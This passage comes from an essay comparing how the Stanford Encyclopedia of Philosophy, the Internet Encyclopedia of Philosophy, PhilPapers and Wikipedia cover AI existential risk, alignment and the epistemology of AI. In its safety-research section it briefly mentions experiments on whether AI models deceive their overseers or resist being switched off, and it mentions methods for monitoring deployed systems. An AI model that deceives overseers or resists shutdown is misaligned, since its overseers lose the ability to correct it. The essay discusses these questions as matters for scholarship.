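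Müller reports that the discussion has "moved to the mainstream" and that avoiding existential risk has become a common theme at the big AI companies. He also sees some of the debate returning from superintelligence to more general risks from AI. The two observations are compatible if the first is mainly about companies and the second about academics, but he doesn't say so. He still concludes, much as he did in 2020, that the risk is worth discussing even if it is very improbable.

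The referees missed a few small errors. The bibliography misspells Yudkowsky's name as "Yudkovski". A walk of 30 steps, each twice as long as the last, now ends at the Moon, whereas in the 2020 text it correctly went almost three times as far.

### Safety research and the reference lists

Müller treats technical AI safety, which he says people sometimes call "alignment", as important and closely related to ethics but separate from it. He objects to framing AI ethics entirely in terms of risk because some moral considerations have nothing to do with consequences, and evaluating consequences is itself an ethical problem. He also objects because some harms are happening already, so they are not risks, and because technical discussions of how to avoid risks are not part of ethics. He wants AI ethics to offer a positive vision as well.

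Most of this is sensible, but it doesn't justify leaving out the findings of safety research. Whether AI systems develop goals that their makers didn't intend is a factual question, and the case for existential risk depends on the answer. Müller includes empirical facts in the section on the environment, where he reports that AI processors used 0.04% of the world's electricity in 2022. But in the section on superintelligence, he cites no experiments on how AI models behave, such as tests of whether they deceive their overseers or resist being switched off. His account of control is also narrow. He says that controlling a deployed superintelligence looks so difficult that the discussion is mostly about giving it the right values beforehand, and he doesn't cover methods for monitoring systems in use.

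Müller's entry also cites a 2023 study in which people saw no significant difference in value between ethical advice from AI and from humans. For the point that a language model might help someone build a virus or hack a database, Müller cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks.

The SEP's sourcing rule doesn't explain the lack of experiments, because the SEP applied it as loosely as in 2020. Other Internet Resources holds six preprints from the site arXiv:

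- the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, led by Yoshua Bengio
- a survey of thousands of AI researchers about the future of AI
- a report on whether AI systems could be conscious
- a paper on what kind of agents language models are
- a paper on AI and propaganda
- Gary Marcus's 2018 critique of deep learning

The main bibliography, supposedly for refereed work, includes OpenAI's system card, a blog post by the company's chief executive Sam Altman, and manuscripts from another preprint site, SSRN. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI was listed under Other Internet Resources in 2020 but is in the main bibliography in 2026. Where an item is listed therefore seems to depend more on where it appeared than on whether anyone refereed it. Müller could have cited experimental preprints in either list if he had thought them relevant.

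Müller's own publications make up five of the 57 works cited in the 2020 section on superintelligence (9%) and seven of the 63 in the 2026 section (11%). The SEP asks authors to keep such references few, and seven is a lot for one section, though Müller has worked on the subject since its early days and edited one of the first collections on it. The number of self-citations matters less than how he treats opposing views. In the dispute over orthogonality, he summarises his own objection and then says only that others, namely Dung, have supported the thesis. A neutral survey would have given Dung's reasons. But Müller thanks Dung for detailed comments on the entry, so Dung at least had a chance to object.

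### Beisbart on knowledge from AI

The SEP's next entry on AI, *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart 2026), was published on 16 October 2026. It starts from AI's successes and asks whether people are justified in believing the outputs of AI systems, whether such beliefs can amount to knowledge, and whether AI can also help people understand things. Beisbart says that the epistemology of AI is not yet an established field, and that philosophers of AI have traditionally been more interested in whether machines have minds.

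Beisbart opens with AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has made predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data show that a large share are highly accurate. He thinks this record justifies believing the next prediction, or at least taking it as an excellent approximation. This argument doesn't require anyone to know how the program works, just as people can rely on a thermometer without knowing any physics. But a track record only supports predictions about cases similar to the ones already checked, which is a much bigger problem for a chatbot, because people can ask it about anything.

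Beisbart gives much of his space to opacity, the difficulty of understanding how an AI system reaches its outputs. He divides the problem into five questions: what opacity and its opposites are, where opacity comes from, why interpretability is valuable, how to get more of it, and how much to expect. Müller covers opacity more briefly, mainly as something that makes bias hard to detect. Beisbart also discusses the justification of results from machine learning, trust, and whether an AI system could itself be a knower, and he compares machine learning with older, pre-programmed AI. None of his section headings mentions safety, deception or alignment, although interpretability matters to people who worry about a system's hidden goals.

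The entry is unusually current for the SEP. Beisbart mentions AlphaGeometry, which proves theorems in Euclidean geometry, and the gold-medal performance of Google's Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He also reports OpenAI's claim in 2026 that a system of 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, which would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. He adds that disputes about the discovery remain. The SEP had not revised the entry by 18 November, so it does not cover results from later in the autumn.

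Opacity matters less in mathematics, which makes it an interesting case for Beisbart's questions. A prediction from AlphaFold 2 comes without an argument, so people have to rely on the program's record or do an experiment. But a person or software can check a proof line by line, and the proof is equally good whether it came from a mathematician or a system nobody understands. An AI system with a terrible record could still provide knowledge this way. It is less clear whether it would also provide understanding, since someone can verify every step of a long proof without seeing why the theorem is true.

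### Other entries and gaps

The logs for the spring and summer archives and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *What's New* (2026) list 42 new entries, of which only Beisbart's has AI as its main subject. They cover about nine of the eleven months to 18 November 2026, with a gap from late June to mid-August. Adam Pease's "Ontology and Information Systems", new on 3 January, is closely related to AI, since formal ontologies represent knowledge so that computers can reason with it.

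Several related entries were revised. Eric Winsberg and Ramón Alvarado updated "Computer Simulations in Science" in February, and Robert Noggle updated "The Ethics of Manipulation" four days after Müller's revision. Revisions followed to Oliver Schulte's "Formal Learning Theory", on the mathematics of learning from evidence, in June and to Daniel Moseley and Eric Juengst's "Human Enhancement" in November. The encyclopedia's general entry on AI, from 2018, is not in any of the three logs.

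None of the 42 new entries is about superintelligence, existential risk or alignment. Müller's bibliography lists SEP entries by other people on autonomy, manipulation, search engines, technology, and the difference between doing and allowing harm, but none on these three topics. The SEP therefore almost certainly had no entry devoted to any of them in March 2026, and probably still had none in November.

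A shortage of refereed literature can no longer explain this. Of the 63 works that Müller cites on superintelligence, 24 are from 2021 or later, and six of those are from *Philosophical Studies*, a well-regarded journal. They cover instrumental convergence, the singularity, what AI systems should align with, and whether an existential catastrophe would be sudden or gradual. That is easily enough for an entry on existential risk from AI, and probably for another on alignment. There are also plenty of qualified authors. David Thorstad, who wrote one of the six papers, "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", co-wrote the SEP's new entry on inquiry, published on 17 November 2026.

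## Comparison with the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, PhilPapers and Wikipedia

Readers who want to know whether superintelligent AI threatens human survival can consult at least three free sources besides the SEP. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (IEP) is a refereed encyclopedia that, like the SEP, dates from 1995. PhilPapers is an online index of philosophical writing, sorted by topic. Wikipedia is a general encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit. The table shows what each offered on this question in late 2026, or in 2025 for PhilPapers.

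| | SEP | IEP | PhilPapers | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a reader finds | A section of the ethics entry on superintelligence and existential risk | A section of the AI ethics article on the singularity and value alignment | A list of 117 works on the singularity, with a short summary | Whole articles on existential risk from AI and on AI alignment |
| First coverage | July 2018, in part of a closing section | Probably 2021 | No date; the summary cites a 2010 paper | Before 2010, in articles on related ideas |
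| Last revision | 27 March 2026 | No date; cites work from as late as 2021 | The list grows as people add works | Continual, with a date on every version |
| Writers | Vincent Müller | John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm | A category editor (summary); many authors (works) | Volunteers, many under pseudonyms |
| Checkers | A subject editor or outside referees | An area editor and usually two blind referees | Journal referees for some works, nobody for others | Other volunteers, after publication |

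### The IEP

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (IEP) is about half the SEP's size and has no funding. James Fieser of the University of Tennessee at Martin founded it and edits it with Bradley Dowden. According to *About the IEP*, it has over 900 articles and 30 subject editors, all professors. Nobody is paid, and the rules forbid advertising and access charges. The IEP therefore has no grant to lose, but it also has no paid staff to format articles or chase late authors.

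The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses double-blind refereeing, which means that referees do not know who wrote an article and the author does not know who the referees are. Its *Help Sheet for Subject Area Editors* includes instructions for removing hidden author data from Microsoft Word files. Editors should contact a referee within two weeks, allow six weeks for the review, decide within a week and give the author two months to revise. If everyone is punctual, an article takes a little over four months from submission to acceptance. But many authors miss their first deadline, and according to the help sheet, an article can stay on the list of reserved topics for years. The SEP has the same problem with its volunteers.

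Blind refereeing lets referees criticise famous authors more freely and makes them less likely to dismiss unknown ones. That suits the IEP, which finds younger scholars more willing to write and advises editors to look for them in databases of recent dissertations. At the SEP, the subject editor who referees a draft has often proposed its author, so the judgment is less independent. But blind refereeing would have been hard to combine with the public drafts on which Müller received so many comments.

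The IEP also publishes much less. Weinberg's weekly lists of 19 October, 26 October, 2 November and 16 November 2026 include three new SEP entries and 19 revised ones. They include only three IEP articles, on the philosophers Emanuele Severino and Andrew Baxter and on the Socratic method.

The IEP's older articles on AI deal with the same puzzles as the SEP's early entries, such as the Chinese room and Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem. The IEP's main discussion of AI risk is in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Gordon, of Vytautas Magnus University in Lithuania, and Nyholm, then at Utrecht. They refer readers to Müller's 2020 SEP entry on ethics for a similar list of debates, so they wrote the article after that entry came out. In the 2026 SEP text, Müller cites a 2021 work by Gordon and Nyholm, presumably this article.

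Gordon and Nyholm, like Müller, start from Good and Kurzweil. They add Stuart Russell's view that superintelligence requires conceptual breakthroughs in areas such as language, common sense and learning, not just faster hardware. Russell and Bostrom differ on how to make it safe. Bostrom's paperclip example suggests that people must give a superintelligent machine the right goal before it starts work. Russell would build a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which is initially uncertain what they are and must learn about them from human behaviour. This uncertainty matters because a machine that might be wrong about what people want has a reason to let them correct it.

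This raises the question of whose preferences should count, which Gordon and Nyholm discuss at greater length than Müller does. They report Iason Gabriel's suggestion, inspired by the political philosopher John Rawls, that people who disagree about values might still agree on fair principles for AI. They then ask how likely such agreement is and cite Anna Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 sets of AI guidelines. Only five principles were prominent in more than half of them: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). This is weak evidence for Gabriel's suggestion, because people who agree on the word "fairness" can easily disagree about what a powerful machine should do to be fair.

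Gordon and Nyholm do not name orthogonality or instrumental convergence. They say that a machine might remove people to make room for paperclips, but do not explain why so many other goals might be just as dangerous. The main objection they report is that superintelligence is a myth, but they give no reasons for this view.

Parts of the article are badly out of date. Gordon and Nyholm write that current AI systems can "only solve one particular task", such as playing chess or Go. They place the singularity in the 2100s, and mass automation and AI governance in a period that starts in the 2040s, although the European Union already has its AI Act. They also present Searle's Chinese room as an argument that general AI is impossible. This was already wrong when the article was published, because Searle's argument is about understanding, not performance.

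Readers cannot easily tell how old an IEP article is, because the IEP does not post publication dates. It suggests citing an article with "today's date", so a scholar who follows that advice in December 2026 will make a text from about 2021 look new. Anyone who wants an older version must look on archive.org or ask the editors for a copy. For a subject like AI, the missing dates are a worse flaw than the SEP's late revisions, since the SEP at least shows readers how old an entry is.

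### PhilPapers

David Bourget and David Chalmers, who wrote the 2010 paper on the singularity, launched PhilPapers in 2009. University library subscriptions support it, and individuals can use it for free. Its sister site, PhilArchive, stores papers that authors upload and uses the same categories. Neither site is an encyclopedia, but some of the volunteers who sort other people's work into topics also write a short introduction with a list of key works.

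In 2025 the main AI category, PhilArchive's *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, listed 16,998 works. Its editor was Eric Dietrich of Binghamton University, who had one assistant. The category's introduction is mostly about whether a thinking machine is possible. It ends with some ethical questions, such as whether switching off an intelligent machine would be murder, but does not cover whether such a machine might harm people.

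PhilArchive's narrower categories vary in how much attention they get. *Ethics of artificial intelligence misc* had 1,396 works, and *impact of artificial intelligence* had 1,198. Both *impact of artificial intelligence* and *moral status of artificial systems* carried appeals for an editor. The boundaries between topics are also hard to follow. The note at the top of *machine ethics* refers readers to at least five neighbouring categories for other work on computers and ethics.

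The category closest to the question about human survival is the one on the technological singularity, where PhilArchive listed 117 works. The category's two-sentence summary explains how an intelligence explosion might happen but not why it might be dangerous. The key works are Good's 1965 paper, a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, a 1998 paper by Bostrom, and Chalmers's paper, which is also the recommended introduction. This list would have been sensible for a newcomer in 2010, but it omits Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and everything published since.

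Keyword search helps only a little. PhilArchive's results for "AI Risk" include a paper on the dangers of AI in healthcare next to one on government policy towards catastrophic risks, so the reader has to know which kind of risk is relevant.

PhilPapers also lists plenty of work that no referee has approved. Of the first 30 items a visitor saw in the main AI category, 12 were unpublished manuscripts, and two people had written 11 of those. The manuscripts' subjects included DNA data storage, neutron beams and American trade policy. Another 15 items were forthcoming in a single journal, *AI and Society*. All 30 were still unsorted, so they are not a fair sample of the whole category.

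This openness is also useful. For example, PhilArchive has Müller's October 2019 draft of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. PhilPapers is probably best for people who have read a survey and want to find the papers it left out.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia gives existential risk from AI more space than the other three do. Its articles on the subject and on AI alignment cover orthogonality and instrumental convergence, as well as surveys of researchers, public statements and proposals for regulation. It also had articles on the technological singularity and "friendly" AI before 2010, at least eight years before the SEP published its general entry on AI.

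An archived copy of the Wikipedia article *Ethics of artificial intelligence* is an example of Wikipedia's shorter treatments. It reports Vinge's suggestion that computers may one day be smarter than humans and that this may be "somewhat or possibly very dangerous". It also mentions a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to build friendly AI. The copy dates from 2013 or later, since the non-profit took that name in 2013. The article tells readers that the worry exists without giving them an argument to assess.

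Wikipedia contributors don't need an invitation, a doctorate or, for most articles, an account. Most changes appear immediately, and other volunteers then check them and may undo them. The rules mainly restrict sources. Any claim that might be disputed needs a reliable published source, and editors may not add original research, which includes combining two sources to reach a conclusion that neither draws. Like the SEP's editors, Wikipedia's generally distrust preprints. But they accept reputable newspapers for many purposes, so they can add a development the day a newspaper reports it, without waiting for a refereed paper.

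Wikipedia's ban on original research would have prevented some of the weaknesses in Müller's entry. Wikipedia also discourages editors from citing themselves at length, and another editor could have added Dung's reasons for defending orthogonality next to Müller's objection. But the ban would have made the entry hard to write in 2020, when Müller had no published overview to follow.

Wikipedia's volunteers can respond quickly to news they notice, but none of them is responsible for rereading an entire article to find outdated information. Weinberg (2026) reported in *The SEP* that *The New Yorker* had published Sheon Han's profile of the encyclopedia on 27 November 2026. Somebody cited the profile in Wikipedia's article about the SEP the same day. Yet that article still gave the number of SEP entries as of August 2022 and placed the project at the Center for the Study of Language and Information,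 which the SEP had left in 2021.

The rules also work only if somebody notices a violation. Wikipedia's article on the IEP repeats the IEP's figure of 8.2 million visitors a year and concludes that the IEP is the most visited encyclopedia of professionally written philosophy articles. The figure cannot support that conclusion, because the SEP publishes counts of hits and page views, not visitors.

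### Slow and signed, or fast and open

Quartz wrote that a reference work should be authoritative, comprehensive and up to date, but called this an "impossible trinity" because it is very hard to be all three. Zalta thought a dynamic reference work could be. Mental Floss' *How Philosophers at Stanford Have Mastered the Online Encyclopedia* agreed, and criticized Wikipedia for its uneven coverage and for having mostly nonprofessional writers. Both criticisms are fair in general, but the SEP's coverage of AI has not been comprehensive or up to date either.

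There is some evidence on accuracy, though it is old. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to review 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which encyclopedia each article came from. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four and three per article, respectively. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors.

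In 2009, George Bragues checked Wikipedia's entries on seven major Western philosophers against the topics that four academic reference works agreed were important. On average, Wikipedia covered 52% of those topics. He found no outright errors but several significant omissions. His method gives Wikipedia no credit for covering anything the academic works left out, which would be a serious limitation in a test on AI, where academic works often cover topics late. Still, the result suggests that omissions are a bigger problem than errors in Wikipedia's philosophy articles.

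A signed entry has an author whose reputation depends on it, and who can decide what matters and make the parts fit together. Wikipedia's articles tend to grow one sentence at a time, and nobody is responsible for the whole. Han gives an example of what a good survey can do for a reader. Just after handing in an essay as an undergraduate, he read the SEP's entry on its topic and realised that his essay "didn't contain an iota of original insight".

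Fast updates matter more for some material than for others. Arguments about AI risk age slowly, and Good's 1965 paper is still a starting point for Müller, for Gordon and Nyholm, and for the PhilPapers category. Someone who learned the orthogonality thesis from the SEP in 2020 would not have to unlearn it now. But claims about what AI systems can do, about laws, or about who takes the risk seriously may be wrong within months. Readers can use the SEP for arguments and Wikipedia for events, though this works less well when an argument depends on recent evidence, such as evidence about whether real AI systems develop goals that nobody intended.

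Small mistakes last longer in refereed works. A reader who sees "Yudkovski" in the SEP's bibliography, or "Vernon Vinge" in the IEP, has to report the misspelling and wait for a correction. On Wikipedia they could fix it in under a minute. But another reader could add something false, and popular articles are better protected against that than obscure ones because more people watch them.

Wikipedia articles can be cited more precisely than entries in either refereed encyclopedia. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article with its date and a permanent link, while the SEP archives its entries quarterly and the IEP's pages are undated. Scholars avoid citing Wikipedia mainly because no identifiable expert takes responsibility for the text.

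### Copying, AI training and AI-written text

The SEP is free to read, but its terms of use restrict copying. As of 2024, authors keep the copyright and give Stanford the exclusive right to publish their entries online. Readers may download or print an entry and send it in private correspondence, including to a closed group of up to 30 people, as long as the purpose is not commercial. They may post a link to an entry anywhere, but not its text. The IEP's editors ask other websites to take down copies of more than 5% of an article. PhilPapers mostly lists works that belong to their authors or publishers, so permission to copy depends on the individual work.

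Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy, change or sell its text, as long as they credit the source and release any adapted version on the same terms.

The SEP's 2024 terms do not mention AI training. They let people crawl entries "for indexing", as search engines do, but training a language model is not indexing, and a company that sells access to the model has a commercial purpose. On a plain reading, the terms do not permit such training. Whether the company needs permission depends on copyright law and, in the United States, on how courts apply fair use. Wikipedia's licence is more permissive about training, though it is unsettled whether a model's output must credit Wikipedia or carry the same licence. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, lists English Wikipedia as 3% of the training mix.

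If AI companies kept strictly to these terms, their models would learn about existential risk from Wikipedia's volunteers rather than the SEP's refereed authors. That would be odd, but the SEP restricts copies partly for a good reason, which is that it wants people to know which text is current. A model trained on the 2020 ethics entry might keep repeating it long after Müller had replaced it.

The IEP has the clearest policy on AI-written contributions. It refuses any article that AI composed "in whole or in part", which, taken literally, covers even a single paragraph from a chatbot. Blind refereeing makes the ban harder to enforce, because a referee who does not know who the author is cannot compare the article with the author's earlier writing. The SEP's 2024 editorial policies do not mention AI, but they commit the editors to discouraging ghost authorship, which could arguably include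 writing by AI. Since August 2025, Wikipedia administrators have been able to delete a new page without the usual discussion if it is plainly the unreviewed output of a language model. PhilArchive may be the most exposed of the four to AI-written submissions, since it accepts unpublished manuscripts and a person with a chatbot can produce them much faster than volunteers can sort them.
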